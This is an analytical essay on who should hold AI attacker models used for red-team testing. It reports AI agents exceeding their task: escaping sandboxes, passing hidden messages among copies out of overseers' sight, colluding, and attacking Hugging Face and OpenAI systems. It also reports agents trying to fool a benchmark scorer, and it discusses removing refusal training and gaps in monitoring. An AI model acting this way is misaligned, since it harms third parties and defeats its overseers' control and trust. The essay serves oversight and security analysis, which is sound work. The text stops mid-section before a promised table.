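# Who may hold attacker AI models used to test society's defenses

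## What an attacker model is and what it means to hold one

An attacker model is an AI model made or configured to carry out attacks so that defenders can test themselves against it. It is the AI counterpart of a red team, a group of people who attack a system with its owner's permission so that the owner can repair the weaknesses they find. Banks, hospitals and software companies have long paid for such tests. An attacker model's target may be a hospital network, software that thousands of firms install, or the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences.

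Criminals would also want a working attacker model. Custody means responsibility for the model, who may run it, what they may aim it at, and the results. Developers, private testing contractors, public safety institutes, national security agencies and vetted companies can all make some case for having custody.

### Three ways to get an attacker model

Training a model produces its weights, a file of numbers. Anyone with a copy of that file and enough hardware can run the model without going through the developer. Companies that sell access therefore usually keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns answers.

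A commercial model turns down harmful requests through two mechanisms. Refusal training, which comes late in development, changes the weights so that the model itself declines. A safety classifier is a separate filter that monitors the model's inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous ones. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) count both as refusal in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, and the two can look the same to a user. The difference matters to someone who wants an attacker model, because the developer can simply switch off a classifier, while refusal training is built into the weights.

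The quickest way to get an attacker model is to switch off a model's classifiers. When SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 through April 9, 2026, the API's biological content filter was off the whole time. The model exceeded all expert human scores on the group's tests of biology knowledge. A model with its classifiers off still has its refusal training, though, and may decline requests.

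A helpful-only model lacks the training that makes a model refuse requests. Bowen and colleagues point out that companies often train for helpfulness and refusal together, so they don't have a helpful-only version left over from an earlier stage and must build one on purpose. Some companies do build them. Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during its development, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received what it called a "railfree" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

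The remaining route is to train the model further for attack. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller set of new examples, can remove refusals and add skill at a particular kind of attack. It requires either the model's weights or a fine-tuning service that the developer offers. Removing refusals is cheap, but it leaves the model with only the ability it already had, which may not be much. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing, and removed a closed model's protections through its own fine-tuning service. Adding skill is harder. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI reported that adversarially fine-tuned versions of its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, did not reach its high capability thresholds.

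### Why a model that refuses cannot test a defense

Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to test how often an AI attacker would get into its network. Out of 1,000 requests, the model refuses 900 and succeeds in 40 of the 100 attacks it attempts, for a score of 4%. The score is this low because the model refused most requests, not because the hospital's defenses stopped the attacks. An attacker with an unrestricted version of the same model would succeed 40% of the time, ten times as often, so the hospital might wrongly conclude from its test that it is fairly safe.

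Changes in the score would mislead the hospital too. If the developer ships an update that refuses 80% of requests instead of 90%, the score doubles to 8% even though the network hasn't changed. If the hospital improves its defenses enough to halve the attacker's real success rate, the score falls only from 4% to 2%, a difference that a small test could easily miss.

The tester could leave refusals out of the count. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in biology, records refusals by the model and blocks by the provider separately, and computes the pass rate only over runs that returned a valid decision. This improves the count, but it corrects the hospital's figure only if the refused attacks resemble the attempted ones. They probably don't, since refusal training targets the most harmful requests. Refusals also add up over long attacks. If a model refuses 10% of the time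 at each of ten steps (again invented numbers), only about 35% of runs reach the end, even without any defense.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists refusals among the hazards that can invalidate a capability score and asks testers to report how many samples refusals spoiled. It also recommends matching the test to the adversary. If the adversary is an amateur with an ordinary chatbot account, the test should include the model's safeguards, because the amateur would face them too. But a hospital preparing for a criminal group with stolen or modified weights has no reason to count on those safeguards.

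### How much refusals hide

The best-known measurement of the difference comes from the research organization FAR.AI. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, took five models from Meta's Llama 3 family, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), removed their safeguards and compared each model before and after. They measured accuracy with a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, whose questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. They measured compliance as the share of openly dangerous requests that a model answered. Their estimate of "effective dangerous capabilities" is the product:

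effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is the difference between this product with the safeguards removed and with them intact.

Accuracy rose with model size, from around 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance with dangerous requests rose from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95% after removal. The exception was Llama-3.3-70B, which complied far more often than the other original models. If all the stripped models reached 95% compliance, accuracy multiplied by compliance would be 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest, compared with less than 0.05 for most of the originals. The gap would widen with size because larger models are more accurate.

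A tester who saw only the safeguarded versions would have found the 405-billion-parameter model about as harmless as the 1-billion one. The paper states three limits to this result. It covers only two model families (the other is Alibaba's Qwen-2.5), it tests models with fairly basic safeguards, and it multiplies two proxies, neither of which is an attack. Removing the safeguards by fine-tuning also lowered the models' scores for answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while another method, which edits the weights directly, did little damage. A tester who strips a model clumsily may therefore end up with a weaker attacker than a skilled adversary would use.

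Two papers from 2026 extend the finding to more models. *RefusalBench* tested 19 frontier models on biological research prompts and concluded that refusal rate ranks them wrongly. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* audited 32 models on generating biological sequences, which is closer to real misuse than answering quiz questions. In that audit, a measure of the models' skill correlated strongly (0.82) with how often they produced harmful output, and it separated models that refusal rate could not. According to the paper, this is likely because stronger models refuse some requests but still produce plausible harmful sequences when they comply.

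### The case for testing before safeguards go on

Bowen and colleagues therefore say developers should test each model both before and after adding safeguards, and report both results. If a model is tested only with safeguards and passes, it may be incapable of harm, or it may be capable but well behaved, and these cases call for different decisions about its weights. If the model is incapable and refuses reliably, they think even open release is likely safe. If it is capable and refuses reliably, the developer may offer it through a restricted API but has to protect the weights. Weak refusals in an incapable model are a warning about the next, stronger model, and in a capable model they are a reason not to deploy it at all.

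In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) could not run the full comparison because they had no access to models without safeguards. In what they call a proof of concept, they used a chemistry quiz as a stand-in. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75%, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. They recommended that government AI security institutes receive models without safeguards, under strict security. In early 2025 they found that outside testers mostly had access only to the safeguarded versions. This has partly changed, as METR and SecureBio's access in 2026 shows.

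A helpful-only model kept for testing is one more thing to steal, and Bowen and colleagues concede that the risk is particularly acute for organizations that retain such weights for research. This objection doesn't defeat their argument, since a thief can also remove the safeguards from a stolen model that has them, but it does mean that testing creates a security risk that somebody has to bear.

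Defenders could avoid the problem by stripping the safeguards from a model that anyone can download, and for many of them that may be good enough. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best downloadable models about a year behind the best closed ones, based on 2025 data. A defender who wants to know what the strongest attacker could do therefore needs a model that the public can't yet download.

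### Testing a model and testing a defense

Most of the work described so far tries to measure how dangerous a model is. A hospital or a DNA manufacturer wants to know whether its own defense would stop an attack, and it cannot learn that from a model's score.

An investigation by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that works for Congress, illustrates the difference between testing chatbots and testing the defenses an attack would face. MeriTalk reports in *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* that investigators got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026, in less than 12 hours of testing on each, and assembled attack plans that GAO judged largely viable. They tested two of the platforms with a scenario about the electrical grid, but this revealed very little about whether the grid would withstand an attack. GAO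 added that the success of a real attack would depend on circumstances beyond what the platforms supplied.

To learn how well a power grid or hospital withstands an attacker model, someone has to run the model against it or a realistic copy. For computer networks, the copy is a cyber range, a simulated network built for practicing or measuring attacks. A range contains the damage, but the accuracy of the results depends on how closely it resembles the real network. Testing on the real network produces more accurate results but can cause real harm.

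One run is not enough, because the attacker's success is partly luck and a real attacker can try again. An attack that works once in fifty attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts. If a hospital withstands thirty attempts, the true success rate could still be nearly 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Results also depend on effort. OpenAI cites a test in which the UK AI Security Institute let models use 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on a cyber range instead of 10 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. Defenses also change with every software update and every new employee, so last year's result goes out of date.

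This affects custody. A developer can measure a model once and then lock the helpful-only version away, but testing defenses keeps the attacker model in use for months, close to live systems, with more people operating it.

### Four powers that make up custody

Custody of an attacker model consists of four powers, which different organizations can hold.

- **Keeping the weights.** Whoever has the file can copy it, modify it and run it without asking anyone.
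- **Running the model.** This requires only a login and can stop when the holder of the weights closes the account.
- **Choosing the targets.** Someone decides whether the model attacks a range, a willing hospital or anything else.
- **Seeing the results.** This includes deciding who else sees them. A list of hospitals that failed, with the way into each, would be nearly as useful to a criminal as the model, which is a good reason for secrecy. A company may also prefer secrecy when the results embarrass it.

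OpenAI and METR divided these powers when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI kept the weights, while METR ran the model through an API and chose the tasks from its own software suite. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR reported that the review had not changed its conclusions, but acknowledged that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

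Contracts can specify in detail how much control each party has over results. The evaluator Apollo Research agreed to work inside OpenAI in November 2026 on terms that thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not of a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

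### Levels of outside access

Structured access means letting outsiders use a model under set conditions while the holder keeps the weights. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) sorts it into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| Level | What the tester can use | What the tester can learn | What the access exposes |
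|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Queries before release, versions from different points in training, helpful-only versions, the model's written reasoning, classifiers on or off | Rough upper bounds on dangerous abilities, the effect of the filters, obvious weaknesses | Harmful abilities that a dishonest tester could put to use |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data without filters, control over how the model picks words, the probability of each word, the classifiers' responses | Abilities that prompting alone misses, and steadier estimates from fewer runs | Clues to the model's size and design; methods of bypassing safeguards, if they leak |
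| AL3, "white-box" | The model's internal states and training signals, custom training objectives, direct inspection of the classifiers | Behavior that outputs do not reveal, possibly including deliberate underperformance | Enough to reconstruct parts of the model, in the worst case its weights |

The levels also cover documents and time. Charnock and colleagues set the minimum at 20 business days, following the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. SecureBio had only eight days with GPT-5.5.

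The order of the levels is a little misleading for attacker models. AL1, the lowest level, already includes helpful-only versions and disabled classifiers, so a tester with "minimal" access can hold a login to a complete attacker model. The scale tracks how deeply a tester can see into a model and how much of the developer's property is at stake, not how much harm the tester could do to a third party. Charnock and colleagues mention this harm, giving the example of an evaluator who uses a helpful-only model for a cyberattack, but they treat it as an extreme case and consider AL2 unlikely to pose significant security risks. Their view may be right for a small group of known evaluators, but it is less convincing for a program that tests hundreds of hospitals.

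Since January the debate has shifted to access during development. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) called for evaluators to have the same access as an employee, arguing that tests of a finished model come too late to catch some failures. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside assessors training checkpoints, source code and data from its monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. There is a separate dispute about how independent such assessors are.

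### Who might hold one, and what could go wrong

Developers already hold attacker models because they have the weights, so testing in-house creates no new copy to guard. But researchers quoted in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) say that labs have often not deployed safeguards on the models they run internally.

Private contractors are paid to attack systems with permission, and one team can serve many clients. But each contractor is another place where logins can be lost or stolen. Public safety institutes have no product to protect, but their access may depend on politics. In September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the UK AI Security Institute would not be able to test the two companies' new models. By October, the Trump administration had reportedly dropped its request that developers not share the models before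 release (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

National security agencies can run classified evaluations, which are tests whose questions, setting or results are state secrets that only people with security clearance may see. In the United States, a classified benchmark also determines which models count as covered frontier models, the label for those with advanced hacking ability. Vetted partners are organizations approved to use a restricted model for defense, and they know their own systems best. Restricted release is now a familiar step for developers. On September 30, 2026, Google limited who could use Gemini 4 Argon instead of releasing it to the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

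Five dangers apply to all of these holders, to different degrees. Theft of the weights is the hardest to undo, because the thief gets all four powers and no one can cut off their access. The research institute RAND grades protection against weight theft from SL1 to SL5, by how capable a thief it can withstand. Borrowed credentials let an outsider run the model under the name of someone with permission, without having a copy of it. The holder can cut off that access if somebody notices the misuse.

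Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or misuses what they can reach. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries use: accounts that expire, access limited to what the job requires, duties divided among several people, and logs of who did what. These work less well against repurposing for offense, where the holder itself decides to turn a testing tool on a real adversary, because authorized staff may be following every access and logging rule. The temptation to do this is clearest for an agency that both defends its country's networks and attacks foreign ones.

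The last danger is that a test reaches real systems. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes two cases from 2026. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, and Claude models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into the systems of outside organizations. Better security for the model weights would not have prevented either incident.

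## OpenAI's in-house attacker models and the Hugging Face break-in

A developer can build an attacker model without asking anyone for access, because it already has the weights, the training software and the computers. OpenAI built one before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. In July 2026, two newer models got out of an OpenAI test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face.

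### Training gpt-oss for attack

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back or put a classifier in front of every copy, so before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI wanted to know what a determined attacker could turn it into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of other open models had reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, although an attacker would alter that version first. The OpenAI team altered gpt-oss themselves and tested the result.

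OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could continue training a finished one. The researchers took the attacker's role and used OpenAI's own best methods for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results. They first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with dangerous requests, until it refused almost none. For biology, they then added web browsing and expert material. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into software to retrieve a hidden string called a flag.

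The team compared the trained versions with OpenAI's o3, a closed model, and with three models that anyone could already download (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). The comparison with o3 measured absolute danger, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability. In biology, OpenAI's safety policy defines "High" as giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. If the downloadable models were about as capable as the trained versions, publishing gpt-oss would give attackers little that they didn't already have.

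Training made a large difference in biology. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the expert baseline. The trained version still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, beating it by one point on the other, and was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In outside tests by SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1.

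Training hardly improved the model's hacking. Its gain on professional-level challenges was smaller than the margin of error, and every model scored zero on five simulated networks unless the testers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general clumsiness, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, rather than to a lack of hacking knowledge. The finding was out of date eleven months after the study appeared, when OpenAI's models were taking over another company's servers.

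The study may have understated or overstated the danger of gpt-oss. The team trained the model on fairly small datasets and gave it simple tools, so a more skilled attacker might have gotten more out of it. But they did not train the rival open models for attack, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, could make open models very dangerous without any single release looking reckless.

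OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own safety leaders, reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High capability in either field. The company then published the ordinary model. It kept the attack-trained versions internal, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and described the training only in outline to avoid instructing attackers. OpenAI had made these versions as dangerous as it could, but there is very little public information about their custody. The study's main text does not describe where OpenAI stored them or which employees could run them.

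### Who tests specially trained versions

The essay *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, by a former OpenAI employee, argues that every leading developer should test versions of its models trained for specific dangerous tasks, because testing only the general-purpose model underestimates what it could do after training to, say, design a new bioweapon. The author found that only OpenAI had committed to such tests, and that its public reports gave limited evidence that it had done them. A commenter who had worked on the first dangerous-capability tests in 2022 recalled that colleagues expected to add this kind of training eventually, but it was still not the norm almost three years later.

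The gpt-oss study is the kind of test the essay asks for, and the essay's argument is strongest for models like gpt-oss, which anyone can download and retrain. The essay's author told one commenter that companies sometimes already have versions specialized for a field and don't appear to test those either. Testing them would take few resources, whereas training a new attacker model for every release would give the developer another model file to guard.

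### The July 2026 test

The models that broke into Hugging Face had no such training. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. It switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking so that the score would reflect everything the model can do. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that the models also ran with reduced refusals. They also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic reviewer of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products.

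One of the two models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other copies of itself. OpenAI ran both as agents, copies of a model that act on their own with tools such as a command line. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR with the AI safety group Redwood Research, attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model. As METR understands it, neither model was a helpful-only model.

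OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, intending to keep it from contacting the internet or other agents. But the agents could all install software through a shared internal service. Agents discovered that they could leave one another messages there, and they used previously unknown flaws in the service to reach the internet. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and used other previously unknown flaws to take over parts of Hugging Face's systems.

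The table lists the agents' actions alongside people's responses. It is based on OpenAI's technical report and the company's longer public account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Dates in 2026 | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Leave their first messages during training runs and reach the internet | A team at OpenAI sees some of this in late May |
| June 26–27 | Gain administrator rights over the software service | OpenAI staff trace an alert to an ExploitGym run; the on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
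| July 4–7 | Overload the service until it fails | OpenAI finds the takeover, rebuilds the service and resumes hacking tests |
| July 8–10 | Set up a new message board, regain internet access and find exposed Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI does not detect this |
| July 11–13 | Attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts off access |
| July 13–18 | Turn back to OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face discloses the attack on July 16; OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its data is affected |
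| July 19–21 | Gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI investigates an alert, connects its models to the attack on July 20 and tells the public on July 21 |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. By July 13, about 1,200 of them had found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 took part in the attack. METR found that agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They joined anyway, largely because they were inclined to help the other agents. Of 533 agents active on the board before the attack began, over 90% joined quickly.

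The agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the agents had reached only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking benchmarks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI first said the models were trying to get the solutions to the test. Hugging Face interpreted the traces left on its servers the same way, Fortune (2026) reported in July. But METR read the agents' messages and reasoning and concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked.

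The reason was that many ExploitGym tasks are impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read that the scorer would also check whether an agent had used the intended weakness, and they expected this check to disqualify them. They spent days looking for a way to fool it, and hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show how it worked. OpenAI had never built the check into its own version of ExploitGym, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags on the first day.

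METR's evidence is the best available because it covers about 1,300 agent transcripts that Hugging Face never saw. Its weakness is that the investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR noticed that Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had misled the investigators on purpose.

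In its August account, OpenAI partly agrees with METR. It says agents continued the attack days after they had the right flags, though it still gives looking up solutions as a main reason for the attack. Under either explanation, the agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. People who run such tests could remove the motive OpenAI first described by keeping the answers off the internet, but an agent with an impossible task and no way to give up would still have a reason to attack the scorer.

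### Who was watching

OpenAI lost control over which targets its agents attacked. It had chosen sandboxed software for them to attack, but they targeted Hugging Face on their own. OpenAI did not lose its weights, and no outsider borrowed a login.

Several people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem by then. The team that saw the message board in late May did not get the news to the leaders who handled the July 5 emergency. In June, the on-call staff knew that agents were using the software service as a message board and as a route through the network, and still advised letting the run continue. OpenAI rebuilt the service in July, which erased the board, but those leaders didn't understand what the board had been for. Hacking tests resumed within two days. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging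 Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

OpenAI was already monitoring its models' written reasoning, but it focused more on employees' use of coding agents than on research tests. It says the monitors it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but this incident is an easy test for them because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what had happened.

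An alert triggered by the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems started the investigation on July 19. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier without OpenAI noticing. Hugging Face had caught the intrusion with an AI system that sorts through its security logs. It announced the attack on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement, though it did not yet know whose model was responsible.

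OpenAI found out when it contacted Hugging Face on July 20 about stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them. Willison (2026) reports this in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on OpenAI's talk at a security conference. Hugging Face had meanwhile found the address of OpenAI's software service in its own evidence, so it might have traced the attack to OpenAI without help.

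OpenAI was slow to make the connection but told the public a day later. It handled disclosure to the Australian government less well. In June, during training, its models got into several government websites without permission. OpenAI apologized on September 28 and acknowledged that it should have told the authorities about its first findings sooner, according to SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*.

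When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to help analyze the attack, the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim studying malicious commands from a criminal writing them, so they blocked the requests. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its program of restricted models for defenders. Hugging Face advises others to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. If only developers may hold models without safeguards, a victim has to wait during an attack for approval from a developer, possibly the one whose model is attacking it.

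### What OpenAI stopped and changed

OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs on July 19 and blocked the benchmark entirely the next day. By July 23 it had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, and it had locked away the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It then moved the family's saved copies into restricted storage, removed them from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. On July 29 it found and shut down one more copy, which had been little used. A company that is constantly training models accumulates many saved versions, and OpenAI took more than a week to account for all the versions of this one family. It also delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs, those for its frontier models.

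The lasting changes are to the controls around the model. High-risk agents must now run in stronger sandboxes, behind two separate layers of network restrictions. OpenAI has extended automatic monitoring of its frontier models' written reasoning to training runs and tests, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying behavior. In the most serious cases, it pages staff at any hour and expects them to pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, on-call staff could identify the run responsible and still let it continue. OpenAI was also working on a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers.

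A later episode suggests that these changes were incomplete. In a November lawsuit, California's attorney general alleged that an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox on September 20 and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before a human stepped in. If the allegation is accurate, OpenAI's monitoring had become much faster since July, but the company still had no automatic way to stop the run. By mid-October, it had paused tool-using training and evaluation of its most capable models until it had stricter safeguards ready.

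### What outside investigators could see

Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had first offered two days and a selection of about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. OpenAI eventually supplied a much larger set, which the investigators checked and found to contain the vast majority of the agents' activity. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

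They could not run the research model, which OpenAI had also barred its own researchers from using, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI also limited the period they could examine to June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first warning signs in May and the attack on OpenAI's own network. The seven agreed questions covered what the agents did and why, but not how training had produced the behavior, whether OpenAI had responded well or whether its planned fixes would work.

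METR had proposed a broader standard shortly before. The Decoder reports that it wanted outsiders to trace misbehavior to the training that caused it and judge whether the developer's remedies would address those causes. METR acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. The Hugging Face investigation covered much of the behavior but not its causes or the remedies. OpenAI published its own account of both, which METR did not see in advance and had no mandate to check.

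OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR reported that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The investigators also said they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Investigators who need an invitation will always face this pressure, however honest they and the company are.

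### Developers as the only holders

The best argument for leaving attacker models with developers is still that it creates no new copies of the weights. The July incident doesn't refute this, but it shows that an attacker model can do serious harm even while its weights stay with the developer.

Developers also have the most expertise and computing power. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss for attack with software that OpenAI had built for its own leading models, and few outsiders could have matched it. In July OpenAI gave some agents far more time to reason than its customers can buy, to find the limit of their ability. A public institute with less computing power might have gotten a lower score and underestimated the models. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could also shut down every copy without asking anyone.

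But OpenAI's expertise in training models did not make it good at containing them. The security staff who could have stopped the agents didn't know what the researchers had seen. A smaller organization running fewer agents on a purpose-built network might have contained them better, although outside contractors also had breaches in 2026.

The main objection is about OpenAI's incentives. With gpt-oss, the company trained the attacker, chose most of the tests, set the passing mark and judged the result, all while it had a product waiting for release. Nothing suggests that the team skewed its findings, and some of its choices made gpt-oss look riskier. But outsiders cannot repeat the strongest part of the test without OpenAI's trained versions, so they would have to build their own attacker from the published weights, probably with weaker methods.

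The incentive to move fast could also weaken containment. OpenAI resumed hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over its software service. There is no public evidence that commercial pressure drove that decision, but OpenAI describes its earlier controls as a balance between security and usefulness, and in July it said that its new restrictions had slowed its research. The slowdown affects OpenAI itself, but much of the damage from the failed controls fell on Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part in a test.

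OpenAI replies that it is not the only judge of its own work. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the work, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. It also brought in METR, Redwood Research and the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings. These checks are real but limited, because the advisory group is internal, CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers, and METR could answer only the questions that OpenAI had agreed to.

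Another reply is that OpenAI's ordinary safeguards would have flagged the agents' actions as dangerous. In experiments after the incident, agents became over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. This is reassuring about OpenAI's products but less so about its in-house tests, which leave those safeguards out on purpose. Those tests could be improved by keeping instructions to stay within the assigned target and a monitor that alerts a human. OpenAI could have kept both on in July because, unlike classifiers that block hacking, they need not stop the model from solving its task.

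OpenAI also calls the incident an outlier caused by impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents that should have been isolated. California's attorney general disputes this in a lawsuit that calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). The lawsuit asks the court for civil penalties and an order to stop the danger.

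According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The court has not tested these claims, and the incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. If most of the undisclosed ones were trivial, OpenAI may be right that July was exceptional. Outsiders can't check this because only OpenAI held the models and the records.

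## Private testing contractors and the breaches of 2026

A developer that doesn't want to be the only judge of its models can pay an outside company to help test them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all hired the same Israeli startup, Irregular, to help test their models' hacking ability. In 2026 all four learned that their models had broken into real organizations from test environments that Irregular had built.

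### What Irregular does for developers

Irregular had 50 employees by September, according to Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*, and had raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital. It builds cyber ranges for developers and tests what unreleased models can do in them. It also works for governments.

The company described the process in August in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Its engineers design a scenario based on real attacks, simulate the target's network and give the model an objective. One scenario tests whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company database without permission. A test usually involves running thousands of simulations on the model awaiting release and at least one other model for comparison. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to finish.

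The developer supplies the model with some safeguards off. In Anthropic's tests, the models ran without the classifiers and misuse monitoring that protect its products, but they kept their refusal training, so they were not helpful-only models. Anthropic's current rules for contractors are written for access through its API, which leaves the weights with Anthropic.

### Who ran Anthropic's tests

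Irregular operated the tests of Google's and OpenAI's models, but Anthropic played a larger part in testing its own models. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic said that outside partners create some of its evaluations and "assist in running" them. In September, it added that all of its breaches happened in evaluations built by a single partner, which Anthropic regularly runs before a release.

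Irregular built the simulated networks and chose the names of the fictional targets. Anthropic wrote the prompt and used it to tell Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic also had its own harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages the run.

This arrangement left it unclear who should check that the network was closed. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its partner. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically had internet access. If so, Anthropic was telling its models that they were offline in an environment whose builder normally provided internet access.

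### The breaches in order

The table follows the order of the breaches, which differs from the order in which the public learned of them.

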